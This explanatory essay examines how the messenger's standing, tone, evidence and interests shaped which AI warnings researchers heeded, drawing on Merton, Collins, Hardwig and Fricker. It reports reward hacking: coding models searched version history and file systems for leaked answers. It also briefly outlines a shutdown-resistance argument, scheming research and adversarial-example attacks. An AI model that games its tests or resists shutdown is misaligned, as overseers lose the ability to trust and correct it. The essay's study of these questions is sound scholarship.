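# How the reputation and tone of messengers affected which AI warnings researchers heeded

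## The four warnings and what it means to heed one

Artificial intelligence (AI) got its name and its first research community at a 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College, and people have been warning its researchers about problems with their methods almost ever since. A few of these warnings became research fields within years, while others met ridicule or silence for decades. A warning, unlike routine scientific criticism, is a public claim that a method or line of research has a serious flaw or danger that its practitioners underrate. Four warnings have come up often enough, and are documented well enough, to compare: that AI systems are brittle, that an attacker can easily fool them, that they satisfy the literal terms of their objectives in unintended ways, and that very capable ones could end humanity.

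### The four warnings

Brittleness is the tendency of a trained system to fail on inputs that differ from its training data. The complaint is older than most of the systems it is now made about. John McCarthy (1984), in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, applied the word "brittle" to expert systems, programs that stored a specialist's knowledge as hand-written rules. His main example was MYCIN, a program that recommended antibiotics for meningitis and blood infections, and that outscored practising physicians when people used it as intended. If a user entered that a patient had cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN would recommend two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. McCarthy noted that the drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely have died of cholera long before. MYCIN's rules could not represent illness or death, so nothing in the program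 could flag the omission. McCarthy was an insider, one of the field's founders, and he was addressing fellow scientists; his 1983 draft of the paper is labelled for the New York Academy. He had been arguing for programs with common sense since 1958.

Learning from data instead of writing rules did not make the problem go away, as *Toward a New Science of Common Sense* (2021) points out. A learned system picks up a relation between inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ from its training examples. The risk arises when the world it meets afterwards follows a different pattern:

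$$P_{\text{train}}(x, y) \neq P_{\text{deploy}}(x, y)$$

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues, 2021) lists stop signs that a car should obey even when they are tilted, half hidden or shown on an LED panel, and others it should ignore because they are on a shirt or the side of a bus. A mismatch of this kind does not guarantee a failure, because its effect depends on which features have changed and how robust the system is, according to *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026).

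An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Email spammers, for instance, misspell words that a filter has learned to associate with spam, so the message gets through but a human reader still understands it. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) treats this as a good example of a realistic attack, and credits Sculley, Wachman and Brodley with a filter that withstood it. With images, the alteration can be too small for a person to see. As the Montreal AI Ethics Institute explains, the attacker starts with a picture that the model labels correctly and searches for a nearly identical one that it labels wrongly, and can even choose the wrong label in advance. Adversarial examples differ from ordinary brittleness because the departures from the training data are "not incidental but designed",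 in the words of *Artificial Adaptive Intelligence* (2026). Security-minded researchers first gave this warning in the 2000s, largely to one another. *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the earliest adversarial examples to their work on spam filters, and dates the wider attention to 2014, after a paper by Szegedy and colleagues reported the same weakness in deep neural networks.

Reward hacking means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designers did not intend. Norbert Wiener described the problem long before it had this name, in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. He wrote that a bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity may bankrupt its owner with a huge stock of unsalable bottles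 before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier. His grimmer example was a learning machine that decides when to press the button in a push-button war. Such a machine can't be trained on real wars, so it would have to learn from war games. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country actually wants, the machine may win "a nominal victory on points" at the cost of national survival. Wiener gave this as a lecture to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in December 1959 and published it in *Science*, so his audience was scientists in general rather than the small group who wrote AI programs. In 2016, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* described the problem in the language of machine learning and reached a wide readership.

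Leading coding models now show this behaviour. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave them hard software problems in an environment from which the answer could not leak. Nearly every model searched for the answer anyway, first in the project's version history and then, in some cases, across the whole file system. Gui attributes this to training environments that did leak the answer, where the models had learned the shortcut. This differs from brittleness, because a system that hacks its reward succeeds at something other than the intended task, while a brittle system can be pursuing the intended task and failing at it.

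Extinction risk is the possibility that advanced AI leads to human extinction. "Existential risk" is a wider term that also covers other permanent catastrophes. In a simple version of the argument, a system far more capable than its operators has an ordinary goal, such as running a power grid cheaply. A shutdown would keep it from reaching that goal, so it has a reason to prevent one, and people who are slower and worse at planning might not be able to stop it. In the nineteenth century, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines taking control. The computing pioneer Alan Turing took the idea to the public in two BBC radio broadcasts in 1951, which Bernardo Gonçalves discusses in a study of Turing's views on machines and society. One of them, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (1951), went out on a discussion programme whose regular panel included a mathematician and a philosopher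 from Manchester.

Not all early messengers were simple alarmists. The statistician I. J. Good is famous for a 1965 paper that called an "ultraintelligent machine" the last invention humans need ever make. Gizmodo points to two parts of the paper that people usually leave out: its opening sentence, which says that human survival depends on building such a machine early, and the condition that the machine be docile enough to tell us how to control it. From the 2000s the main advocates were Eliezer Yudkowsky and the small nonprofit institute he founded, working outside the universities. By May 2023 the signatories of a one-sentence statement on extinction risk included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most-cited computer scientists. Sceptics can test the other three warnings, for example by misspelling a word to see whether a spam filter misses it, but nobody can run the extinction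 case to check this one.

### The camps

Researchers tend to hear warnings as members of a camp, a group that shares methods, venues and loyalties. Two camps have dominated AI in turn. The first, symbolic AI, builds programs out of explicit symbols and hand-written rules, and led the field from the 1950s into the 1980s. In 1985 the philosopher John Haugeland nicknamed it "good old-fashioned AI", or GOFAI. The second, deep learning, trains large networks of simple artificial neurons on data, and has led since the early 2010s. Earlier neural network research was marginal for decades, and *Neurons spike back* (Cardon, Cointet and Mazières, 2018) describes it as "mocked and ostracized" by the symbolic camp.

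Cardon and his co-authors draw their evidence for the reversal from citation data. They searched a large index of scientific publications and found 106,278 on the neural-network side, using terms such as "perceptron" and "deep learning", and 65,522 on the symbolic side, using terms such as "expert system" and "theorem prover". They then tracked the ratio between the two sides' cited publications over time. They also took 27,656 publications that mention "artificial intelligence" and mapped which of the 100 most cited authors appear together in reference lists. The map fell into two clusters. Some of that split probably reflects subject matter, since researchers writing about theorem proving have little reason to cite work on image recognition, and search terms identify topics more reliably than loyalties. Still, the map is consistent with two communities that mostly read their own members'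 work.

The other three camps formed largely around warnings, and none of them has ever dominated the field. Machine-learning security grew out of work on spam and malware in the 2000s. Deep-learning researchers paid it little attention until 2014, when adversarial examples became a popular topic. AI safety, which deals with systems that pursue the wrong objective or escape human control, was a fringe concern with a handful of advocates in the 2000s. It gained a foothold in machine learning in the mid-2010s, and the leading AI companies now employ safety researchers. AI ethics deals mainly with harms that people already suffer, such as discrimination, surveillance and a lack of accountability, and it became a visible, separate field in the later 2010s. Safety and ethics researchers both criticise the mainstream, but they are not necessarily allies.

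### What counts as heeding

Heeding a warning means responding to it, and some responses take far more time or money than others. Citing a paper takes a minute, doing a doctorate on the problem takes years, and changing a product takes company money. The three grades below are based on these differences.

| Grade | What people do | Trace it leaves | How the trace can mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledged | Cite or discuss the warning | Citations, published replies | The citation may be hostile, or a formality |
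| Researched | Work on the problem themselves | Papers by others, benchmarks, research programmes | Work can go on for years without a solution |
| Acted on | Change practice, products or funding | New product features, company policies, budgets | The change may have another cause, such as a new law |

Citations are the easiest evidence of heeding to count, but also the weakest. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) calls them noisy and "imperfect signals of intellectual reception". It studies co-authorship instead, reasoning that people who write a paper together have fully engaged with each other's research. Co-authorship is a stricter test, but it misses researchers who read a rival camp's work closely and never collaborate with it.

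Adversarial examples show how far apart the grades can be. The paper by Szegedy and colleagues has thousands of citations, and by November 2019 the security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2018) was keeping a list of more than 1,000 papers on the subject, so the warning had plainly reached the grade of "researched". Around the same time a team at Microsoft asked 28 organisations, including banks, hospitals and government bodies, how they protected their machine-learning systems, and most said they did not. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues, 2020) reports that only 5 of the 28 said they had a working knowledge of the field and only 6 were ready to assign staff to the problem. A large majority lacked the right tools, though the paper gives the number as 25 of 28 in one place and as 22 of the 25 that gave a usable answer in another. One security analyst said the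 topic "looks futuristic" next to phishing and malware. Many analysts assumed that the popular software libraries from big companies were already secure against such attacks, and some organisations expected their cloud provider to deal with them.

The sample is small, includes no startups, and leans towards security-sensitive industries, which if anything should have been better prepared. It also covers organisations that use machine learning more than those that develop it, and Siva Kumar and colleagues mention that Google, Microsoft and IBM had all announced initiatives to secure these systems. "Changed no product" is therefore a fair description of most of the organisations they interviewed, but too strong for the industry as a whole.

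Inaction also needs careful interpretation because a company may listen to a warning but have no defence to install. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2021 that defences were struggling to keep pace with attacks. *Position* (2025), a paper on adversarial attacks against language models, judged that a decade of considerable effort had brought slow progress even on "toy" versions of the problem. An unchanged product therefore shows a failure to heed only if nobody listened, and not if the threat ranked below others or no good remedy existed.

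### Standing, tone and being right

Standing is a messenger's reputation among the researchers being warned, as distinct from public fame. Wiener was famous enough that a magazine interview titled *Machines Smarter Than Men?* billed him as "Noted Scientist", but his standing with the people who wrote AI programs was less secure. Much of his 1960 article rests on a checkers program that could beat its own programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Arthur Samuel of IBM, the best-known builder of such programs, replied in *Science* four months later. "A machine is not a genie," he wrote, in a passage that Today in Science History reprints, and apart from the occasional malfunction, nothing comes out of it that has not been put in. Wiener had opened his article by rejecting that same assumption. As for heeding, his warning received an acknowledgement and a rebuttal.

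Tone is the manner of a warning (hostile, mocking, alarmed, measured), and content is what it claims, but the two are easily confused. Wiener's article is fairly measured. He declined, for example, to predict when machines would play master chess, because he was no chess expert. The newspapers were less restrained, and Freethink's *AI doomerism isn’t new. Meet the original alarmist* reproduces a clipping about him headlined "Machines That Think Held Evil". A researcher who knew Wiener's views only from the press would have met a different tone from the article's. Samuel's later comments also blur the line, because he judged Wiener's conclusion in words that seem to describe his temperament. Samuel (1981), in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, praised a different paper by Wiener as "level-headed" and said that in it, unlike in the 1960 article, Wiener saw no great harm in computers.

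Whether researchers heeded a warning is also a poor guide to whether it was right. Wiener was right that a machine can satisfy its stated objective and defeat its owner's purpose, but AI researchers built no substantial research programme on the point for decades. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, both leading figures in AI, proved in *Perceptrons* that there were things the simplest neural networks could not compute, and they doubted that adding layers would help much. Their proofs hold, but their doubt, which helped to marginalise neural networks for years, turned out to be badly wrong. McCarthy was right that expert systems were brittle, but today's most capable systems did not come from the remedy he favoured, which was to express common sense in formal logic.

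People remember ignored warnings that came true better than those researchers were right to ignore, so a collection of famous cases will make ignoring warnings look more common and more foolish than it was. The warning about extinction risk cannot yet be checked against an outcome. The 2023 signatures are good evidence that more eminent researchers had come to take the warning seriously, but much weaker evidence about whether it is true. How much weaker depends on what had persuaded the people who signed.

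## Three explanations of why some warnings were heeded

As a student in Tübingen, Marius Hobbhahn spent several years talking to academics about the dangers of advanced AI, and he found post-docs and professors the most dismissive. *Lessons learned from talking to >100 academics about AI safety* (Hobbhahn, 2022) gives three possible reasons. Their status depended on their existing field, which may have given them a motive to carry on as before. They also far outranked him. Finally, in many years with machine-learning systems they had seen AI fall short of what was promised, which may have made them doubt anyone who predicted highly capable AI. Hobbhahn had met only a handful of professors, some of whom were intrigued, and he told readers not to treat the pattern as strong evidence.

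His guesses are instances of the three general explanations of why researchers heed some warnings and not others: interests, standing and evidence. All three explanations fit what he saw, and they also fit many better-documented cases.

In 1942, the sociologist Robert Merton described four norms that scientists expect one another to follow. Universalism means judging a claim by impersonal criteria, whoever makes it, and disinterestedness means putting the truth ahead of personal gain. The other two are the open sharing of results and organised scepticism, which means testing claims before accepting them. If AI researchers always followed these norms, evidence alone would decide which warnings they heeded. People who explain researchers' responses by the messenger's standing think researchers often depart from universalism, and those who explain them by interests think researchers often depart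 from disinterestedness.

### Standing and tone

Researchers can read only a small fraction of what their field publishes. *The Matthew Effect in Science* (Merton, 1968) cites a finding that any one chemist reads about half of one per cent of the articles in chemistry journals. Researchers therefore use cues, such as the author's name, to decide what deserves their time. Merton proposed that a finding is more visible when an eminent scientist introduces it than when an unknown one does. He saw this as part of a wider pattern in which famous scientists get too much credit for a contribution and unknown ones get too little for a comparable one. He called the pattern the Matthew effect, after the verse in the Gospel of Matthew about giving more to those who already have.

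Much of Merton's evidence came from the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman's interviews with Nobel laureates. One physicist recalled being irritated, before he was famous, when a well-known man got the credit for something obvious they had both worked out. He said he was now probably getting credit for other people's ideas. Merton trusted such testimony because the laureates were admitting that they had an advantage, not complaining that they had been wronged. They are still an unusual sample, since they all eventually won recognition.

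The strongest part of Merton's argument is that favouring famous authors can be sensible. A scientist who has made several important contributions is more likely than average to make another. Readers therefore read that scientist's next paper more closely and so get more out of it, which confirms their habit. But they apply this filter before weighing the argument, so a good argument may fail to persuade researchers because they never open the paper.

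Merton also retold an anecdote in which the filter failed. Lord Rayleigh, one of the most eminent physicists of his time, submitted a manuscript to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, but his name somehow came off it. The committee rejected it as the work of a "paradoxer" (roughly, a crank). When the members learned that Rayleigh had written it, they found that it had merit.

The effect's usual strength is less clear. Merton cited a study by the American Psychological Association in which the author's identity accounted for 15 to 23 per cent of psychologists' choices of what to read. That is a large share, but about four-fifths of the choices depended on other things, presumably the topic above all. He also cited a survey of American physicists in which Nobel laureates had an average "visibility" score of 85 and physicists without any awards scored 17. Some of that gap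 must reflect better work. Merton admitted that almost nothing was known about how often editors and referees favoured well-known authors.

Several people have explained the reception of AI warnings by the messengers' reputation or tone. In Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity*, David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, recalls that until quite recently most academics dismissed research on alignment, the attempt to make AI act according to human values, as "very fringe". Naomi Saphra, who studies the inner workings of language models, compares their suspicion to what people feel when someone tries to recruit them to a religion. The historians Pamela McCorduck and Daniel Crevier thought the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus was so scornful that people didn't listen to his criticism of AI. The psychologist Gary Marcus has complained that leaders of deep learning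 adopted his points without crediting him.

Hobbhahn had similar experiences with tone. Most academics disliked alarmism, and they took him less seriously if he opened with human extinction than if he opened with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see why a neural network does what it does. They tended to ignore blog posts but would take a paper seriously, even if it hadn't been peer reviewed. His advice to avoid alarmism is plausible, but his comparison doesn't isolate the effect of tone. Opening with a technical problem instead of extinction also changes the claim, and the milder claim is easier to accept in any tone.

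### Evidence

The rival view is that researchers ignored many warnings because the messengers offered only arguments. On this view, researchers respond to demonstrations of a failure that sceptics can reproduce themselves. A good demonstration makes the messenger's reputation nearly irrelevant, because sceptics can check the result without trusting the messenger.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Physics* (1998) sets out the general case for this view, drawing heavily on the work of the physicist and philosopher Allan Franklin. Scientists can argue for a result in ways that don't depend on who obtained it. They can check that the apparatus reproduces something already known, rule out other causes, or see whether a different kind of instrument gives the same answer. None of these checks guarantees a correct result, and physicists use as many as they can. On this view,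 the checks together give good reasons for belief, and scientific communities mostly respond to those reasons.

For AI, some of the most direct evidence comes from a small pilot study. In *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, Gates and Burns (2022) asked 28 researchers with papers at the main machine-learning conferences to read introductions to AI safety and rate each from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how far they agreed with it and how informative it was. A series of posts by Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning professor at Berkeley, ranked highest. Long, philosophical pieces by Ajeya Cotra and Joseph Carlsmith, who both worked for a charitable foundation, ranked lowest, although people already worried about AI tended to admire them. In their comments, the researchers asked for empirical evidence and complained about philosophy, speculation and an emphasis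 on fear.

That seems to support the evidence explanation, but the same researchers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers, which is a request about the messenger. The ranking is ambiguous too. A recorded talk by Gates, who was not an AI researcher, did about as well as an article by Sam Bowman, an established language researcher, and better than material from Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook. If standing were all that mattered, Russell should have rated well above Gates, but the participants knew that Gates was running the survey. One reader of the results pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mention existential risk, so researchers may have liked them because there was little to object to.

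A deeper difficulty is that people can misinterpret evidence. A paper described in Transformer compares research on "scheming", in which an AI system secretly pursues goals of its own, to the ape-language experiments of fifty years ago. It blames the failures of those experiments on confirmation bias and insularity. A small, close-knit group that expects rogue behaviour may likewise read too much into a model's output. If so, a sceptic who reproduces the output exactly can still reject the warning, because the dispute is over what the output means.

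### Interests

Sociologists of science have developed this problem much further. The best-known argument comes from Harry Collins, who studied a dispute among physicists over gravitational waves, faint ripples in space that Einstein's theory predicts. In 1969 Joseph Weber of the University of Maryland announced that a large aluminium bar in his laboratory was detecting about seven a day, but six other experiments found none.

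Collins saw a circle in this failure to replicate, which he called the experimenter's regress. A physicist can tell whether a detector works only by knowing whether it gives the right result, but the right result depends on whether detectable waves are reaching the Earth, which is what the detector is meant to find out. Collins said in Physics Today's *Questions and answers with Harry Collins* that such an argument can go on forever because experimental skill is largely tacit, meaning that nobody can fully write it down. Weber could always reply that his critics had built their detectors badly. He did criticise all six experiments, and some of his opponents criticised five of them.

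The dispute still ended, and by 1975 nearly everyone thought Weber was wrong. Collins wanted to know what had brought about this "closure", as sociologists call it. *Detecting Gravitational Radiation*, Feiten's set of teaching slides on Collins's account, lists the grounds that physicists gave Collins for trusting one experiment over another. They included the experimenter's personality, the size and prestige of the university, a reputation for running a huge laboratory, the style of presenting results, and nationality. Collins thought that a forceful publication by one critic, whom he called Q, had been decisive. A member of Q's group told him that an ordinary paper reporting no result "would have just sunk without trace". This suggests that a harsh tone doesn't always hurt, although Q was an insider attacking an outlier, and an outsider attacking the whole field might have fared differently.

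Collins concluded that scientists break the regress by negotiation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his view as being that their career, social and cognitive interests drive that negotiation, along with the perceived usefulness of a result for future work. Much of his evidence concerns reputation, so his case also supports the explanation based on standing. Andrew Pickering put the interests explanation more bluntly. He wrote that particle physicists accepted the weak neutral current, a disputed effect, because they could see how to "ply their trade more profitably" in a world where it was real.

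Researchers can respond to warnings this way without being dishonest. Shapin (1995), in *Here and Everywhere*, a review of the sociology of scientific knowledge, points out that logic alone doesn't determine what to do with an unwelcome observation. A community can count it against a theory, set it aside, or file it away for later, and the community's goals guide the choice. Filing away describes well how AI researchers treated Wiener's warning about literal-minded machines. Shapin also rejects the idea that social factors merely contaminate science. On his account, pure universalism was never possible, because scientists can personally check only a fraction of what they know and so have to judge whom to trust for the rest.

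The best reply to Collins is a closer look at the same case. The critics had exchanged data and analysis programs with one another, and they had tried Weber's preferred method of analysis on their own data and still found nothing. They had also fed pulses of known energy into their detectors and picked them up, whereas Weber could not detect such pulses. Weber had admitted to a programming error that created false signals, and he had reported simultaneous events in two detectors from data recorded four hours apart. Franklin thinks physicists made a reasoned judgment from this evidence without needing a formal rule, and he seems right. Feiten adds that physicists can mention prestige and still have had scientific grounds. Collins (1989), in *Review of How Experiments End*, pressed a rival historian on who decides what counts as reasonable. That question still matters in AI, which has many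 camps, while Weber and his critics at least agreed about what a gravitational wave was.

People who explain AI research by interests usually mean careers and money. The sociologist Mikel Olazaran explained the early fight over neural networks this way. More recently, a former OpenAI researcher told Transformer that the company set "a much, much lower bar" for claims about how good AI would be than for talk of its downsides. A former employee, possibly the same person, said that expecting trouble with clearance affected which projects people took on. Some explain safety research by interests too. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, has attributed the popularity of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out a network's internal computations, to the views of Anthropic's leadership and associated grantmakers. Saphra and her co-author Sarah Wiegreffe joked that students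 need advisors, funders need grant recipients, and "there is free pizza".

Hobbhahn saw a milder version of this among academics. Many asked how they could contribute, but they were often more eager to relabel their existing topic as safety research than to change it, and even those who agreed that the problem was serious rarely did anything differently. *Analysis of AI safety surveys for field-building insights* reports that researchers with five years' experience or less were more sympathetic to alignment research than more experienced ones. Researchers' interests could easily explain this, since newcomers have less invested in existing methods. But newcomers also learned the field when AI systems were already more capable, so they may have started from different evidence.

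### What each explanation predicts

If standing and tone determine which warnings are heeded, the messengers who succeed should be eminent insiders who speak moderately. Interest in a warning should jump when a famous person adopts it, even if there are no new findings. The effect should be strongest on acknowledgement, because reputation works mainly by directing attention, but it could also extend to what researchers work on. Merton thought that eminent scientists focus other people's work, and gave the example of Freud, who drew psychologists to a range of ideas that lesser-known scientists had largely reached too.

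If evidence determines which warnings researchers heed, an obscure or irritating person with a reproducible failure should persuade more of them than a celebrity with an argument. Researchers should take up the warning soon after the demonstration, or once others have the means to repeat it. The most likely grade is "researched", because a measurable failure gives people a score to improve. Companies should act once somebody has a remedy that passes the same tests.

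An interests explanation is harder to state precisely, because hearers want different things. If it is right, academics should welcome a warning that creates publishable problems for people with their skills. Companies should act when customers, investors or regulators make inaction expensive, and otherwise do no more than research or public statements. Adversarial examples led to much research and little protection, which fits this explanation well. That history fits the evidence explanation about as well, since no reliable defence existed.

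| | Standing and tone | Evidence | Interests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who gets heeded | Eminent, moderate insiders | Anyone with a reproducible failure | Anyone whose warning brings the hearers work or money |
| When | After a famous person adopts the warning | After a demonstration that others can repeat | After a change in funding, jobs, demand or law |
| Likeliest grade | Acknowledged | Researched | Researched if it yields papers, acted on if inaction costs more |
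| What would count against it | Quick uptake of an unknown or abrasive critic | Years of neglect after a clear, cheap demonstration | People accepting a warning at real cost to themselves |

The explanations can also apply to different levels of heeding. A famous name might get a warning read, a demonstration might get people working on the problem, and a company's finances might determine whether its product changes. In that case, it is better to ask at which stage each warning stopped having an effect than to ask which factor "decided" the outcome.

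### Telling the explanations apart

The cleanest test would keep the content fixed and change the messenger. One reader of the survey by Gates and Burns suggested showing researchers the same articles with the bylines swapped, so that a respected machine-learning researcher appears to have written Cotra's. If the ratings changed with the names, the cause would be the messenger's standing. Gates liked the idea but thought the team would probably lack the money, time and access to researchers to try it, and was willing to treat "status is important" as pretty well established anyway. That conclusion seems premature, given how well Gates's own talk had done.

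In 1968, Merton proposed finding discoveries that scientists of very different rank had made independently, and checking whether other researchers cited the higher-ranked scientist sooner and more often. Without an experiment, the closest substitute is to apply this test to warnings that two people gave separately. But Merton's article also suggests that eminent scientists tend to emphasize their central idea and play down the rest more than others do, so a gap in citations could reflect clearer writing instead of reputation. The two warnings also need to be close in date, or the later messenger will have evidence that the earlier one lacked.

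The order of events can help explain why researchers heeded a warning. The relevant dates are when the argument appeared, when somebody first demonstrated the failure, when a prominent person endorsed the warning, when money or regulation arrived, and when uptake rose. Uptake that begins before any endorsement is hard to attribute to the messenger's standing, and uptake that begins long after a clear demonstration is hard to attribute to evidence alone. But these events often happen close together, and a case is informative only when years separate them. Hobbhahn found that his conversations about AI safety had become much easier over about three years. In that time AI had become far more capable, respected academics had joined the field, and he had become more senior and perhaps better at explaining himself, so his experience can't be used to separate the effects of these changes.

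The remaining test is to look for people who accepted a warning against their own interests. In physics, Weber's critics persuaded him to calibrate his detector with electrical pulses, although he could have disputed the method. Feiten reports Collins's judgment that Weber weakened his own position by accepting it. A purely self-interested man would have refused. Comparable cases in AI would be a company that delays a profitable product because of a warning, or a researcher who gives up a successful line of work for the same reason.

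Such cases count against the explanation based on interests, but they don't show whether the messenger's standing or the evidence persuaded people. They are also easy to misread. Transformer accuses AI companies of "safety-washing", in which leaders warn of catastrophe and then present themselves as the responsible people who must build the technology first. If so, a warning that appears to hurt the company is part of its sales pitch. Someone determined to find a hidden interest will nearly always find one, so the test is fair only if the investigator writes down what the hearers stood to gain or lose before looking at how they responded.

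### Counting the false alarms

All of these tests depend on which cases they include. Merton illustrated the neglect of unknown scientists with John Waterston, whose paper on the speed of molecules the Royal Society rejected as "nothing but nonsense", and Gregor Mendel, whose work on heredity met so little response that he stopped publishing it. Both are remembered because they were right. Nobody collects the papers that really were nonsense, which the Royal Society's referees must also have rejected.

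Suppose, for example, that researchers hear 200 warnings over several decades, of which 20 are right. They heed 15 of the 20 right ones and 30 of the 180 wrong ones. They ignore the other 155, and are correct to do so in 150 cases, or 97 per cent. A historian who works from the warnings that people still remember will find only the five that researchers were wrong to ignore, and will conclude that researchers ignore people who turn out to be right.

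This selection also favours some explanations over others. In every remembered case the messenger was right, so a lack of good evidence looks like a poor excuse and historians blame snobbery or self-interest instead. For most of the 150 forgotten warnings, weak evidence would have been a sufficient explanation. Hindsight also makes the evidence in the remembered cases look stronger than it did at the time. Speaking to Physics Today, Collins described a similar effect as "distance lends enchantment", meaning that scientific work looks more decisive to people who are further away from it.

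Researchers can also heed a warning or a claimed discovery that is wrong. Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves led several groups to spend years building detectors, so its grade is "researched" even though the signals were spurious. Physicists did detect gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments. In AI, the clearest example is Minsky and Papert's doubt about multilayer neural networks.

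The remedy is to start from a list that someone made before the outcomes were known, such as every critical paper submitted to one conference or every objection in one year's correspondence, and track what happened to every item. For the British Association, that would mean reading the other paradoxers' manuscripts as well as Rayleigh's. Nobody has an equivalent list for AI. The warnings about brittleness, adversarial examples and reward hacking are all remembered because engineers now meet these failures routinely. Comparing them can help explain why one sound warning spread faster than another, but it can't show how often researchers dismiss sound warnings, because the false alarms needed to complete the count are mostly lost.

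## When it is reasonable to judge a warning by who gives it

If most warnings are false alarms, researchers have reason to look at who is giving one before they spend months on it. Giving a claim less weight because of who makes it is a source discount. Everybody discounts sources, usually for good reasons. A plumber's opinion of a boiler, for example, deserves more weight than a neighbour's. People whose warnings AI researchers ignored have often blamed snobbery, and some of them may be right. But researchers who listened to an eminent person and ignored an obscure one were biased only if the discount was too large, given how reliable the messenger was and what other evidence the researchers had.

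### Relying on other people's judgment

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig listed things he believed without having the evidence himself, such as that smoking causes lung cancer and that his car kept stalling because the carburettor needed rebuilding. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of these beliefs, but not for all of them. Hardwig argued that a belief is rational if the believer has good reason to think that someone else has good reasons for it, even if the believer could never follow the expert's reasoning. He had struggled unsuccessfully with first-year calculus and doubted that he could grasp the evidence for relativity, but he didn't think it irrational to accept the theory.

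Hardwig also drew the stronger conclusion that anyone who took Kant's advice to think for themselves and applied it to every subject would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred to experts. In his view, patients whose doctors disagree shouldn't read up on the illness and diagnose themselves. Oddly, he thought that an expert's opinion gives a layperson a reason to believe a claim but isn't evidence that the claim is true. In *Experts, Evidence, and Epistemic Independence*, Almassi rejects this but agrees that laypeople depend on experts, which seems the better position. If doctors diagnose a disease more often in people who have it than in people who don't, then a diagnosis is evidence of the disease.

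Deferring to experts gets harder when they disagree. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, suggested that a novice can compare the experts' arguments, credentials, interests and past records, and the number of other experts on each side. Novices can't follow most of the arguments, though they may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Interests are often easier to discover. Goldman cites a study of published reports on new cancer drugs, in which 38 per cent of those with non-profit sponsors reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5 per cent of those with drug-company sponsors.

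Goldman thought that track records might be the best guide, and he argued that even novices can sometimes tell who was right. Few people today can judge whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on the day will know. Nobody can check a warning about extinction in time, so hearers have to go by the messenger's record on other questions.

All of this advice is for novices, but the researchers who hear warnings about AI are mostly experts. Goldman borrows the philosopher Philip Kitcher's account of how experts judge one another, a process Kitcher calls calibration. Scientists rate a colleague by comparing the colleague's opinions with their own, or with those of people they have already rated this way. This works well as long as the scientists are mostly right. But a warning contradicts its hearers' opinion, so researchers who calibrate will rate the messenger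 lower for holding the view in dispute. Calibration can therefore mislead them about warnings even though it works well for ordinary papers.

*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* points out that people faced with conflicting experts can assess either the issue or the experts, and that assessing the issue is unpromising for novices because they lack the training. Machine-learning researchers have the training to assess claims about neural networks, and can often test one they doubt. Those who judge such a claim by its source do so because they lack time, which is a weak excuse when the test would take an afternoon. Judging by source is more reasonable when the warning rests on philosophy or long-range forecasting, where most machine-learning researchers are novices too.

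### Unfair disbelief

*Testimonial Injustice* (Fricker, 2007) begins with a scene from the screenplay of *The Talented Mr Ripley*. Marge Sherwood correctly suspects that Tom Ripley has murdered her fiancé. Her fiancé's father, Herbert Greenleaf, silences her by saying "there's female intuition, and then there are facts". Fricker calls this testimonial injustice, which happens when prejudice makes a hearer give a speaker less credibility than they deserve. Greenleaf loses a chance to learn who killed his son, and he wrongs Marge by treating her as someone who can't know things. He probably means well, and may not notice that he is using her sex against her.

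Fricker thinks hearers need stereotypes because they have to judge a speaker's credibility quickly. Some stereotypes are reliable, such as "doctors know more about medicine than bloggers do." On her account, discounting a speaker's word is unjust only if prejudice has made the discount too large. Prejudice can also make hearers believe a speaker too readily, which she calls a credibility excess. An AI example might be a famous researcher whose offhand prediction gets more attention than their forecasting record justifies.

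AI's critics may not fit Fricker's central case, which concerns prejudice about social identity, such as sex or class. When computer scientists dismissed Dreyfus or Yudkowsky, they were more likely prejudiced against Dreyfus for being a philosopher and Yudkowsky for lacking an academic post. Fricker distinguishes systematic from incidental injustice, and these cases look incidental. A philosopher whom engineers ignore can get a hearing elsewhere, though the engineers may still miss something important.

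### How much the messenger should count

Hardwig and Fricker are compatible, because one defends source discounts of the right size and the other condemns those that prejudice has inflated. What is missing is a way to work out the right size. Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, provides one. Let $D$ mean that the danger is real and $W$ mean that a particular messenger warns of it. Then:

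$$\frac{P(D \mid W)}{P(\neg D \mid W)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(\neg D)} \times \frac{P(W \mid D)}{P(W \mid \neg D)}$$

The posterior odds that the danger is real (after the warning) equal the prior odds (before it) times the likelihood ratio. The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the messenger is to give the warning if the danger is real than if it isn't. A messenger who would warn either way has a ratio of 1, so hearers should ignore the warning.

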